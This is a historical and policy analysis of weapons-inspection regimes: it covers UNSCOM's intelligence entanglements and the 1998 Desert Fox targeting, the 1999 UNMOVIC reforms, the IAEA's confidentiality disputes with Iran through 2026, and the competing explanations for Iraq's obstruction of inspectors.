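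The difference of one is trivial, but the figure of 49 depends on how Arkin grouped the targets. The two official categories that plainly concern the regime, "Command and control" and "WMD security", add up to 38. He presumably found the other 11 among the Republican Guard headquarters, the helicopter bases and the oil installation. *Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino, 2005), an article from the US Air Force's Air University, gives a breakdown of the sites struck, and the Iraq Inquiry reproduces the British government's count.

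| Category | On the target list, from Arkin's table | Struck, from Conversino's article | Attacked, from the British count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 34 | 32 | 27 |
| Command and control | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Security units said to protect weapons | 18 | 18 | 30, together with weapons industry |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 11 | (see above) |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Airfields | 6 | 6 | 6 |
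| Oil refinery or its pipework | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 97 | 94 |

The British government said that all 30 sites in its largest group were involved in Iraq's weapons programmes. It seems to have counted the barracks and headquarters of the security units together with the factories and laboratories, since the two groups, of 12 and 18 sites, add up to 30. Its disagreement with Arkin is therefore mostly about how to classify the sites. The Special Republican Guard both hid weapons and guarded Saddam, so its barracks could count as either a weapons target or a regime target.

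Arkin's more serious claim was that the folders UNSCOM had put together on each building it planned to inspect "became the basis for the targeting folders" that pilots and missile crews used. If so, this was large-scale secondary use of inspection information, and it did not require any inspector to be a spy.

Some of the target list fits his claim well. It named individual battalions of the Special Republican Guard and their separate barracks. It included the computer centre of the Special Security Organization and, under a bland official name, the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the secretary who by Ritter's account ran the concealment. Ritter's team had spent years studying these people and units. In the 1991 war the coalition had hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection, but in 1998 such installations made up a fifth of the list. UNSCOM monitored all the suspected missile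 plants by camera and had catalogued the machines inside them that Iraq would find hardest to replace.

General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, allowed his planners to bomb only sites they had identified with high certainty. According to Arkin, this rule gave inspection data a great deal of influence. The planners could not locate chemical or biological weapons precisely enough to satisfy Zinni, but they could locate a missile test stand or a guard barracks.

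Still, a target list does not show who supplied each address. Arkin relied on the list and on communications with almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts, and he did not trace any target to a specific UNSCOM folder. Planners could have found many of the targets without inspectors. The defence ministry and the Ba'ath party headquarters were not secret, and American aircraft had already bombed Saddam's quarters at Radwaniyah in 1991. Conversino agrees that the planners benefited from UNSCOM's information, but he attributes their knowledge of the air defences, the largest category of targets, to years of patrolling the no-fly zones. He also cites Arkin elsewhere in the article, so his agreement may not be independent.

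Even the details about the guard barracks could have come from inspectors' reports, U-2 film, defectors such as Hussein Kamel, or the radio traffic that the NSA had been decoding since March. If they came from the radio traffic, the planners were using by-product intelligence that Washington had kept for itself. The target list supports the general claim that what UNSCOM learned helped the bombers, but it cannot show how many targets they would have missed without it.

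A White House denial in March 1999 did not settle this either. Its spokesman David Leavy told CBS News that nobody had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM for "regime-change activities" in Iraq. But Berger, the national security adviser, had already said that Desert Fox was not meant to remove Saddam, so by the administration's own definition, choosing bombing targets was not a regime-change activity and Leavy's denial did not cover it.

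### The reports of January and March 1999

The *Washington Post* had known about the radio interception since the autumn, but withheld the details because American officials said publishing them would harm national security. It printed its main story on 6 January 1999, the same day as a similar report by the *Boston Globe*. The *Post*'s story (Gellman, reprinted in *UNSCOM colluded with US*) relied on people close to Annan. They said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States listen in on Saddam's security forces, and that Washington had used this to undermine the Iraqi government. One of them said the UN could not be party to overthrowing a member state.

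Annan's spokesman contradicted them within hours. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) records him saying that Annan had no evidence of any kind, "only rumours". The spokesman added that UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, not the Secretary-General, that Butler had denied the allegations when Annan asked him, and that Annan was not pressing Butler to resign.

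This statement is hard to take quite at face value. Some of Annan's advisers had told Gellman that spreading his concerns was partly a way to press Butler to resign. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) cites a source with access to Annan's staff who said that both Annan and the Clinton administration were fudging, because Annan wanted Butler out and could not risk an open quarrel with Washington. In his 2012 memoir, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, Annan wrote that Butler's leadership had been "a gift to Saddam" and referred to a growing body of evidence. That is closer to what his advisers said in 1999 than to what his spokesman said. The advisers' motive is a reason to be cautious about how they described the evidence, but American officials confirmed within two days that the radio interception had taken place.

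The official American account changed quickly that week. On 5 January the White House, the State Department and the CIA declined to comment. On 6 January the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said that to his understanding the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noticed that he had denied only a purpose. His statement was consistent with an operation meant to find weapons that also produced information Washington could use against Saddam, and other officials were already describing such information as a by-product.

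The next morning the *New York Times* reported on its front page that officials now admitted American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness* quotes the story. By 8 January officials had confirmed the radio interception in some detail, and one of them called the unrelated intelligence "a kind of windfall".

Officials still denied having planted agents on UNSCOM without its knowledge. On 23 February a State Department spokesman said charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM could only serve Saddam's propaganda. On 2 March Gellman published his report on the antennas hidden in the camera relay stations. The CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would neither confirm the story nor repeat their denials.

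The refusal to comment in March left the January admission in place, because the two concerned different operations. The government did abandon its general assurance in March that every American on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but that is at most weak evidence for the antenna story.

Some other details in Gellman's report would be odd if the operation had never existed. UNSCOM's technical staff picked up unexplained radio bursts from the ground when U-2s flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed coded transmissions, and told Tehran that Americans seemed to be running an interception operation from the UN's headquarters. Britain intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the NSA for an explanation, which it reportedly never got. The eavesdropping that UNSCOM had approved at that time used portable recorders and couriers carrying tapes, so it would not have produced such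 transmissions. But all of this came from Gellman's sources, and nobody else has confirmed it.

In January Butler said he had never approved helping any government for its own purposes. In March his spokesman said he had no knowledge of the antennas. Associates told Gellman that Butler had said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Ekéus did not believe the story, but he said UNSCOM had always opposed being used as cover for spying.

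Ritter's criticism of the United States changed. When he resigned in August 1998, he complained that it was not backing the inspections strongly enough. In January 1999, *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) quoted him as saying that "the U.S. killed UNSCOM" by bombing Iraq and had ruined its own credibility. In February the *New York Times* described a forthcoming book in which he wrote that nine CIA officers had been in Iraq on an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996, and might have organised it. The newspaper noted that he did not offer proof for all his claims. His two complaints are compatible, because a government can exploit an inspection body for intelligence while restraining its inspections. But the claim that the officers might have organised the coup attempt needs better evidence than their presence in Iraq at the time.

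Russia treated the January reports as confirmation of what it already believed. On the night the bombing began, its ambassador to the UN, Sergei Lavrov, had said that Butler's report distorted the facts and that the crisis was artificial. After the *Post*'s story, he said the newspaper must have had proof. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief* remarked that Russian officials rarely trusted Western newspapers so readily when the stories were about Russia. Russia had long wanted Butler removed, and it soon called for UNSCOM to be abolished.

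In 2002, FAIR complained that American newspapers were describing UNSCOM spying as an Iraqi allegation when their own reporters had established it as fact. Officials had acknowledged the radio interception and the undercover Americans, so FAIR was right about those, but it was wrong to treat the hidden antennas as equally well established.

### How well the American defence holds up

The Clinton administration pointed out that UN resolutions called on governments to help UNSCOM, including with intelligence. This is a good defense of the radio interception, since Ekéus had approved it and UNSCOM wanted the results. But being asked to help inspectors does not obviously entitle a government to keep what it overhears for its own use.

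There is also evidence that the help fell short. In September 1996 Ekéus gave the director of the CIA, John Deutch, a memo complaining that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January but had not seen the data. American officials said in 1999 that they had passed on everything relevant, but if Ekéus's memo was accurate, they had not done so by September 1996.

If Gellman's account is right, the resolutions do not justify the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM neither asked for them nor got anything from them. His sources said that neither chairman knew about the antennas, but that the CIA told Duelfer, the American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Even if the sources were right about him, UNSCOM had not consented, because a deputy on loan from the State Department could not give its consent by keeping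 the operation from the chairman.

Officials also said that Iraq had brought the problem on itself by giving Saddam's bodyguards the job of hiding weapons. This is largely true of the radio interception. It explains why the eavesdroppers heard Saddam's security arrangements, but not what Washington did with the recordings. The argument does not apply to the antennas, which reportedly picked up ordinary army traffic. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

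According to Gellman, American officials had a different reason for building the second system. They wanted access to Iraqi military communications without depending on a multinational body that might stop operating. They decided that the intelligence was worth the risk of discrediting international arms control because discovery was unlikely.

Officials who thought the operation might discredit arms control in general evidently expected other governments to draw conclusions from it, which also weakens Rubin's argument that UNSCOM was unique and set no precedent. His argument does not excuse either operation, since it concerns only how much harm each did elsewhere.

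### Why inspections stopped and did not resume

The press reports cannot have caused the loss of access, because Iraq had already ended inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and by 6 January 1999 UNSCOM had been out of the country for three weeks. Iraq's suspicion of spying may have contributed, since it was among its complaints of 5 August. Annan wrote in his memoir that allegations from inside UNSCOM had already weakened Butler's position by then and had helped Iraq win Russian support.

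Iraq's behaviour suggests that it was more concerned about sanctions than spying. It kept demanding relief from sanctions, which it thought it would not get however much it cooperated. In August it stopped the surprise inspections but allowed the monitoring to continue, and in October it left the cameras in place. If it had known or strongly suspected that the relay stations were bugged, it would probably have wanted them removed first.

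The bombing then made it much harder for inspectors to return. The Iraq Inquiry cites Marc Weller, a professor of international law at Cambridge, who traced three consequences to Desert Fox. Iraq ended all cooperation, arguing that inspections would only be used to prepare more attacks. The Security Council reached a stalemate. Several governments resolved not to vote again for a finding that Iraq was in breach, because the United States and Britain had treated the last one as permission to use force. None of these consequences depended on the press reports, although Arkin's article would have helped Iraq make its argument against inspections.

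The disclosures weakened the case for sending UNSCOM back to Iraq. Governments that wanted it replaced had to argue before January that Butler was biased or the inspections too aggressive, but afterwards they could quote American officials on how UNSCOM's eavesdropping had been used. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

The Council had been divided before the stories appeared. Porter Goss, the Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee, suspected that the leaks came from people who wanted a weaker inspection body. If he was right, the disclosures were part of a campaign against UNSCOM that was already under way. It is difficult to say how much difference they made. Even American support for UNSCOM was weakening. In the *Post*'s first story, a senior American official defended UNSCOM but said only that some body with integrity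 had to verify Iraq's compliance, not that it had to be UNSCOM.

On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term when his ended in June. In March a UN panel on how to restart inspections recommended, among other things, that inspectors should receive intelligence but not pass it back. The Security Council's permanent members then argued for most of the year, with the United States and Britain wanting to keep up the pressure of sanctions and Russia, France and China wanting to ease it.

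On 17 December 1999, a year after the bombing, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate. The Iraq Inquiry records that China, France and Russia abstained. The new inspectorate's rules were meant to prevent the abuses Iraq had complained about, but Iraq did not let its inspectors in for almost three years. Iraq's refusal is probably the best evidence that UNSCOM's reputation for spying was not the only reason it kept inspectors out.

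## The rules written for later inspectors, 1999 to 2026

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up the panel that proposed new rules for inspectors in Iraq, chaired by a Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim. Its 20 members met from 23 to 27 February and again from 22 to 27 March. Gellman's report on the relay stations, which revealed the hidden antennas, came out between the two sessions. Two members knew UNSCOM's intelligence work at first hand. One was Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, who had known about the antennas, according to Gellman's sources. The other was Nikita Smidovich, who had gone to Israel with Ritter in 1994 to ask for help.

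Amorim (1999) sent the Council the panel's recommendations on 27 March in *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note*. The paragraphs on staff, equipment and information do not mention the spying charges. The panel had decided to keep to technical questions and leave politics to the Council, and it did not explain which abuse each recommendation was meant to prevent. Still, most of the recommendations correspond to a problem that had occurred, or had reportedly occurred, at UNSCOM.

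In December 1999 the Council turned many of these recommendations into instructions. Resolution 1284 created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and required its head to draw up a plan that took account of the panel's work. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and diplomat who had run the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1981 to 1997, took the job in March 2000. He delivered the plan in April, titled *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (UN Security Council, 2000).

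| Problem at UNSCOM | The panel's recommendation, 1999 | UNMOVIC's plan, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lent, paid and debriefed most inspectors | Direct UN employment where possible, with limits on free staff | UN pay and contracts; free experts only with the chairman's express approval |
| American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations | Specifications for all monitoring equipment; independent buying of new technology | UNMOVIC's own division orders, installs and maintains equipment |
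| Inspectors' findings went to national intelligence services | A one-way relationship with intelligence providers | One office receives all intelligence; none goes back |
| Washington kept information unrelated to banned weapons | No use of the monitoring system for purposes outside the resolutions | Intelligence only on matters within the mandate |
| The chairman decided almost everything alone | A commission that meets every three months and can consider Iraq's complaints | A College of Commissioners that advises the chairman |

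### Staff, equipment and oversight

The rules on staff changed the most. The panel wanted every appointee to count as an international civil servant under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNSCOM had done nearly the opposite, borrowing most of its inspectors from governments.

While an inspector is on a UN contract, he no longer has to keep secrets from his employer, because the UN employs him. The panel also asked for an "enforceable" service agreement, but conceded that this would need the full cooperation of member states. A government that wanted to debrief a former inspector would be unlikely to help the UN punish him for talking. In practice the UN's main sanction was dismissal, and Blix promised to dismiss anyone he found working for another agency.

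The panel asked for specifications covering all the equipment that inspectors installed in Iraq, "including power units", but didn't explain why it singled these out. The members may have had the antenna story in mind, since a hidden receiver needs electricity and few people would think to open a power supply. The recommendation to buy new technology independently was weaker, since it applied only "as appropriate". Blix's plan made UNMOVIC responsible for installing and maintaining its own equipment, which would have made it harder for a government's technicians to build a relay station and maintain it for years. But UNMOVIC was still to obtain equipment "in cooperation with" governments as well as UN buyers, and specifications give little protection unless someone opens the equipment and checks that it meets them.

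UNMOVIC got less oversight than the panel had suggested. The panel had thought that a representative of one of the Council's non-permanent members might chair the new commission, which might also hear Iraq's complaints about inspections. Under Blix's plan, the executive chairman chaired the College of Commissioners, which was to review the work and advise him. The College met at least every three months, while UNSCOM's members had met twice a year, but it was not much of a check on the executive chairman because he chaired it.

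Nobody had established exactly what the new rules needed to prevent. When Scoblic and Rice, in *Anticipating Inspections*, asked Blix in June 2000 what he would do differently from UNSCOM, he said he was not sure what UNSCOM had done. He had read the allegations, mostly in newspapers, but had not investigated them and did not think he needed to, which was reasonable for someone with an organisation to build. He was following the practice he had set up at the IAEA.

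### How UNMOVIC handled intelligence

The panel recommended that the substantive relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only". Applied strictly, this would have ruled out UNSCOM's radio interception, which depended on governments' code-breakers, as well as its work with Israeli experts on U-2 film and the debriefings at Gateway in Bahrain.

UNMOVIC replaced some of this help with its own. It employed people who could interpret aerial photographs. It also bought satellite pictures from commercial suppliers, which Blix told the Iraq Inquiry had not been possible in the 1990s. It still received pictures from the United States and France. The plan of April 2000 had included a field office in Bahrain, but UNMOVIC sent its teams through Cyprus instead and did not use Gateway. Blix thought it had been a bad idea to debrief UN inspectors on an American base.

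Blix also wanted to limit where intelligence could enter the organisation, as he believed it had entered UNSCOM at many points. Only the chairman and an Office for Outside Information could accept it. One specialist in that office would judge whether it was credible and pass it on only to people the chairman named. In June 2000 UNMOVIC held no intelligence, and Blix did not want any until he had hired the specialist.

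Governments kept a good deal of control under this system. Blix told Scoblic and Rice that if he wanted to use a tip in an inspection, the supplier should judge whether this was safe for its source. He had done the same at the IAEA, and without such a promise governments would probably have supplied less. But a government that could refuse permission could also influence where inspectors went. The one-way rule limited what states could get from inspectors but did not make them share everything relevant, and UNMOVIC was no better able than UNSCOM to find out what a government had withheld.

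The panel accepted that inspectors might need a "dialogue" with providers to clarify and refine what they had received. Blix's plan also let UNMOVIC tell providers what it was particularly interested in. A government asked about a specific factory would learn from the request that the inspectors suspected it. Blix was open about making such requests, and told Scoblic and Rice that UNMOVIC would not wait silently for offers. But he limited UNMOVIC to looking for banned weapons, which excluded finding Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns.

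Despite these rules, Iraq refused to let the inspectors in until 16 September 2002. Blix told the inquiry that Iraq changed its mind mainly because of the American military build-up. UNMOVIC inspected from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion.

### Whether inspectors should report back

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group led by the physicist David Albright, thought the one-way rule was a mistake if it barred inspectors from telling governments anything. It argued that inspectors need to tell a government what came of its tip, so that the government can revise its assessment and provide better information. If an informer's claims keep proving false, his handlers should learn this and stop relying on him. The institute added that governments would share more if they could see that inspectors used their information properly,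 and that such two-way exchanges had been vital to many of the best inspections of the 1990s.

The institute did not want inspectors to spy. It opposed missions that conflicted with the inspections or fell outside the mandate, and it wanted any exchange of information to follow a controlled procedure. Such exchanges can help inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA relies partly on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites, and that its older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

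Some of the institute's examples go further than others. Asking a supplier country about a machine inspectors found in Iraq helps them do their own job. Giving a government evidence to prosecute an exporter is secondary use, though most people would think it harmless. Telling a government that its informer was right about a building is harder to classify. It helps the government judge the informer, but it also confirms what is in a building the government may later want to bomb.

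UNMOVIC's experience in 2003 supported the institute's point about bad sources. Blix told the Security Council in February that one piece of intelligence had led inspectors to documents about enriching uranium with lasers. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he said that other tips had led them to sites with no banned items. Iraq is now known to have destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, so these failed tips were sound evidence that the intelligence services' informants were unreliable.

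Blix told the inquiry that, despite the one-way rule, UNMOVIC had "probably" let providers know whether their tips had led to anything. Under a strict reading, they would have had to wait for his reports to the Council, but he thought the more flexible practice reasonable. He also gave some feedback in public. On 5 February, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had shown the Council two satellite pictures as evidence that Iraq had cleared a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix replied that the pictures were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

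The United States heard, publicly and probably also privately, that inspections were not confirming some of its intelligence, and it invaded Iraq a month later. A fuller exchange, source by source, might have made some analysts more doubtful, but lack of feedback does not seem to have been the main problem. The institute's argument is stronger for a long inspection, where a provider has time to improve its information, than for one that lasted less than four months.

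Blix's public report also shows how easily inspectors can disclose by-product intelligence. He told the Council that some of the fruitless searches had turned up conventional munitions, which proved that Iraq was moving ordinary arms around the country. He had good reason to say so, because Washington was treating such movements as evidence of banned weapons. But this was information about the Iraqi army that fell outside UNMOVIC's mandate, and the Council included the two governments preparing to attack. A ban on trading information would not have prevented the disclosure, because UNMOVIC had to report to the Council and wanted nothing in return.

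This suggests that the content of the inspectors' answers matters more than whether sharing is one-way or two-way. The panel's "dialogue" could cover inspectors telling a government only whether a tip had led to banned items, provided the reply went through a single office and someone recorded it. That would give governments most of what they need to judge a source. Neither the panel nor Blix defined the allowance that precisely, so he had to decide case by case how much to say.

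### The photographs shown to Blix

About two weeks before the invasion, John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, showed Blix photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed they could only have come from inside his office. He asked how Wolf had got them, but Wolf would not say. Blix described the meeting a year later in a *Guardian* interview, which the Mail & Guardian reprinted as *Blix* (2004).

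He could think of two explanations. A member of his staff might have given the pictures to the Americans, which he thought unlikely but could not rule out, or somebody might have broken into UNMOVIC's secure fax. A staff member who passed on the pictures would have done what the UN employment contract was supposed to prevent. The staff rules would not cover a government breaking into the fax, because they govern only what inspectors give away.

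Blix also suspected that the Americans had bugged his office and his home in New York. He had UN specialists sweep both, and held sensitive conversations in restaurants or in the street. His evidence was trouble with a telephone line, which he admitted might have been "something trivial". Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004), a Reuters summary of the same interview, stressed that he had no hard evidence. The photographs are better evidence of a leak, because Wolf had them at the meeting. But the only evidence for this is Blix's own account of the meeting and his judgement that no other source could have supplied them.

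Washington had a motive for wanting the picture of the drone. Before the war, American officials heavily emphasised Iraqi drones as evidence that Iraq could deliver banned weapons. UNMOVIC later concluded there was "no technical evidence" for this, according to Arms Control Today. Duelfer, who by then was advising the American search for Iraqi weapons, had told the Senate that Iraq tested drones with a range well beyond the permitted 150 kilometres.

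Blix seems to have protected the information he considered most sensitive without relying on any government's goodwill. He told the *Guardian* that UNMOVIC never discussed the places and times of surprise inspections by telephone or sent them electronically, and that people carried the instructions by hand.

### The atomic agency and Iran's accusations

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its agreements with the states it inspects require it to keep their information confidential. UNMOVIC owed Iraq no such duty. As Blix pointed out in 2000, it had no such agreement and reported to the Security Council. A regulation of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, restates the IAEA's duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information that it learns through its inspections.

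The agency also keeps secrets for its informants. The IAEA (2009) said that its reports on Iran had described all the outside information that it had both corroborated and received the providers' permission to share with Iran. A government could therefore give the agency an allegation and keep part of the evidence from Iran, while Iran's own disclosures went into reports that other governments read. That gave Iran some reason to see the arrangement as one-sided, though the agency would probably have received fewer tips without it.

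Iran was complaining about confidentiality long before the recent wars. In a letter available from the IAEA, it dated its first formal protest to 12 September 2005, when it asked the director general to protect what it had told inspectors, particularly in his reports to the agency's governing board. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reported a later complaint by Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, that the reports were too detailed and that the press obtained them before the agency declassified them.

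The complaint about the press is well founded. On 13 November 2026 the agency sent governments a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press obtained it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an exclusive on the Iranian news site Tabnak, gave what the site called the text of the report, in Persian. Once a report has gone to dozens of governments, it is very hard to tell who leaked it, and the agency's staff are only some of the possible sources.

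Iran has also made a far more serious accusation. In September 2026, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, from the state news agency IRNA, reported Iran's claim that breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had exposed sensitive information, which others later used to sabotage nuclear facilities under the agency's inspection. The report is good evidence that Iran made the accusation, but a government's own news agency cannot establish that it is true. To prove it, Iran would have to show that a particular piece of information reached the saboteurs and that it came from the agency, not from another source such as the saboteurs' own spies.

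The attacks on Iran do not supply the missing proof that inspectors passed on secrets. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The main enrichment plants had been publicly known for years, so neither country needed the agency to locate them. Details of the plants' layout, or of where Iran stored its enriched uranium, would have been more useful, but if the attackers had them, the bombing does not show who disclosed them. Reports leaked to newspapers may embarrass the agency, but they are not evidence that an inspector passed anything to Israel.

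Iran's answers to the agency could also help an attacker without being leaked. In November 2025 the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and on its uranium, including its location, quantity and level of enrichment. The director general sends his reports to both the board and the Security Council, where the United States, which has bombed Iran's nuclear sites, is a permanent member. If Iran answered every question, the United States would be entitled to read where the uranium was. Choosing targets from such a report would be secondary use, and the agency could do little to prevent it.

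The agency stopped its verification work when the bombing began in June 2025, and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the board passed its resolution. In a letter of 2 February 2026, quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threat of attack continued. A second war began on 28 February, and the United States and Israel hit nuclear facilities again.

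Since then inspectors have visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its obligations. The agency said in its report of 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. This means the agency does not know whether any was diverted, not that it has found a diversion. Before the first war it had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a bomb.

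Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported that Gharibabadi, by now deputy foreign minister, said in mid-November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. Iran therefore justifies keeping inspectors out mainly by the danger of another attack, and also complains of leaks. The two are connected, because a state that expects to be bombed has more to lose from any disclosure. Shortly before the first war, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency cancelled its planned visit when the fighting started, then asked in February 2026 to go. In November it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

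## What Iraq was protecting, and why monitoring can cost more security than it gives

After the invasion of March 2003, American forces and a special search team, the Iraq Survey Group, looked for Iraq's banned weapons. David Kay, who first directed the search, said that everyone involved had expected the job "to be easier than it has turned out to be", as quoted by Brookings (2016). Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, wrote the final report. He had expected to find more weapons. According to PBS (2004), he concluded that Saddam had chosen not to keep militarily significant amounts of them between the wars of 1991 and 2003.

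If Iraq had so little to hide, it is hard to see why it spent years obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this, while enduring sanctions, the Desert Fox bombing and finally an invasion. George W. Bush later wondered why a Saddam without weapons would "subject himself to a war he will almost certainly lose". Pauly (2025) quotes the remark in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq in *The art of coercion* that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings that the invading forces captured.

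Scholars and officials have mainly suggested that Saddam was bluffing to frighten his enemies, protecting the people who guarded him, or afraid to admit how much Iraq had lied.

### A bluff to frighten Iran

RFE/RL's report on Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate said that Saddam had deliberately left people unsure about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran. The two countries had fought from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons and missile attacks on Tehran had saved him. Proving to the UN that he had disarmed would also have shown Iran that he was weak.

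*Regime Strategic Intent* (Iraq Survey Group, 2004) bases much of its account of Saddam's aims on interviews with captured officials. Senior officials all saw Iran as Iraq's main enemy in the region, and the group judged that Iran was the chief reason Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended. But fear of Iran better explains why he wanted real weapons in the future than why he would have pretended to have them in the 1990s.

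The officials did not describe an urgent need to bluff. No Iraqi decision-maker told the survey group that Iran or Israel had posed an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003. The former army chief of staff thought his observers would see an Iranian invasion force gathering. If Iran attacked with chemical weapons, the army planned to hold out until other countries intervened, and Tariq Aziz hoped that close UN monitoring of Iraq might force them to. That hope fits poorly with the idea that Iraq's safety depended on nobody knowing what weapons it had.

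Duelfer's inspectors also found that until late 2002 many senior officers were unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons. Their uncertainty would have helped a bluff, but it could just as easily have resulted from Saddam's habit of telling his subordinates very little. Prisoners' statements after the war also need caution, because the survey group warned that many prisoners feared prosecution and blamed people who had died or fled. A former minister might well have preferred to say that Iraq had been bluffing Iran rather than lying to the UN.

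Pauly found no new evidence for the bluff in the captured records. Coe and Vaynman, citing a 2018 article by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, go further, writing that ample evidence contradicts the bluff and none corroborates it. Pauly's wording seems safer because Duelfer did report a policy of ambiguity, although the published support for that policy is mostly indirect.

### The men who guarded Saddam

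Koblentz argued that Iraq obstructed inspectors to shield the organisations that kept Saddam alive and in power. UNSCOM had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, so a search would also have shown how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed to question the Special Security Organization, which used the same radio network to hide weapons and to guard Saddam.

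During these years the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts all failed, but they gave him reason to take the danger seriously. According to Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Koblentz, almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a palace, the security organisation or a similar site. In the captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security.

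The timing of Iraq's obstruction is better evidence of what it was protecting than the pattern of blocked sites, because Iraq would also have blocked those sites if it had been hiding weapons there. In a 2004 reassessment that Pauly quotes, the CIA concluded that Iraq's major concealment operations had ended in 1995. UNSCOM then asked to visit more palaces and military sites, and the confrontations continued until 1998. The guards were therefore unlikely to have been protecting an arsenal in those later years.

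Some of the obstruction may have been meant to protect Iraq's weapons expertise as well as Saddam himself. The survey group concluded that he wanted to keep that expertise, with as little foreign intrusion as possible, so that he could resume weapons work after sanctions ended.

### The danger of admitting old lies

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* that the UN would be less likely to lift sanctions if Iraq's leaders revealed more about their weapons programmes, but would not lift them if the leaders kept denying what they had done.

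In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the director of the weapons programmes, told a scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to write only about activities that were "known already". Aziz feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. It hoped that inspectors would find nothing to contradict its declaration and would soon leave.

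As part of the cover-up, Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, had to strip a laboratory to its frame, remove the topsoil and build an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium. Iraq also hid documents showing that it had used up or destroyed its missile propellant, because the same papers would have revealed another past violation, that it had made one of the ingredients itself before 1991.

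Saddam also had trouble controlling what his own officials disclosed. Braut-Hegghammer describes pervasive principal-agent problems, in which subordinates do not reliably do what their leader wants. According to Pauly's summary of her explanation, officials feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. An incomplete answer to an inspector might therefore have reflected an official's fear rather than an order to deceive.

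At a recorded meeting in May 1995, Aziz recommended admitting that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme, because Iraq's defenders on the Security Council could not explain away such a large gap in its account. Kamel was willing to admit some things but advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied making the weapons.

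Then Kamel defected and told the UN and the CIA about them. Within a week an Iraqi official had written a report on which weapons programmes Kamel knew about and which of those Iraq had declared. According to Obeidi, officials packed hidden documents, videotapes and centrifuge parts into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and a security officer hinted that inspectors should look there.

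The CIA later accepted that this performance had been a genuine attempt to tell the truth without losing face. At the time, though, inspectors learned from it that Iraq's effort to make biological weapons had been larger than they suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was very good at deceiving them. Their reaction gave Iraq little reason to think that further honesty would help.

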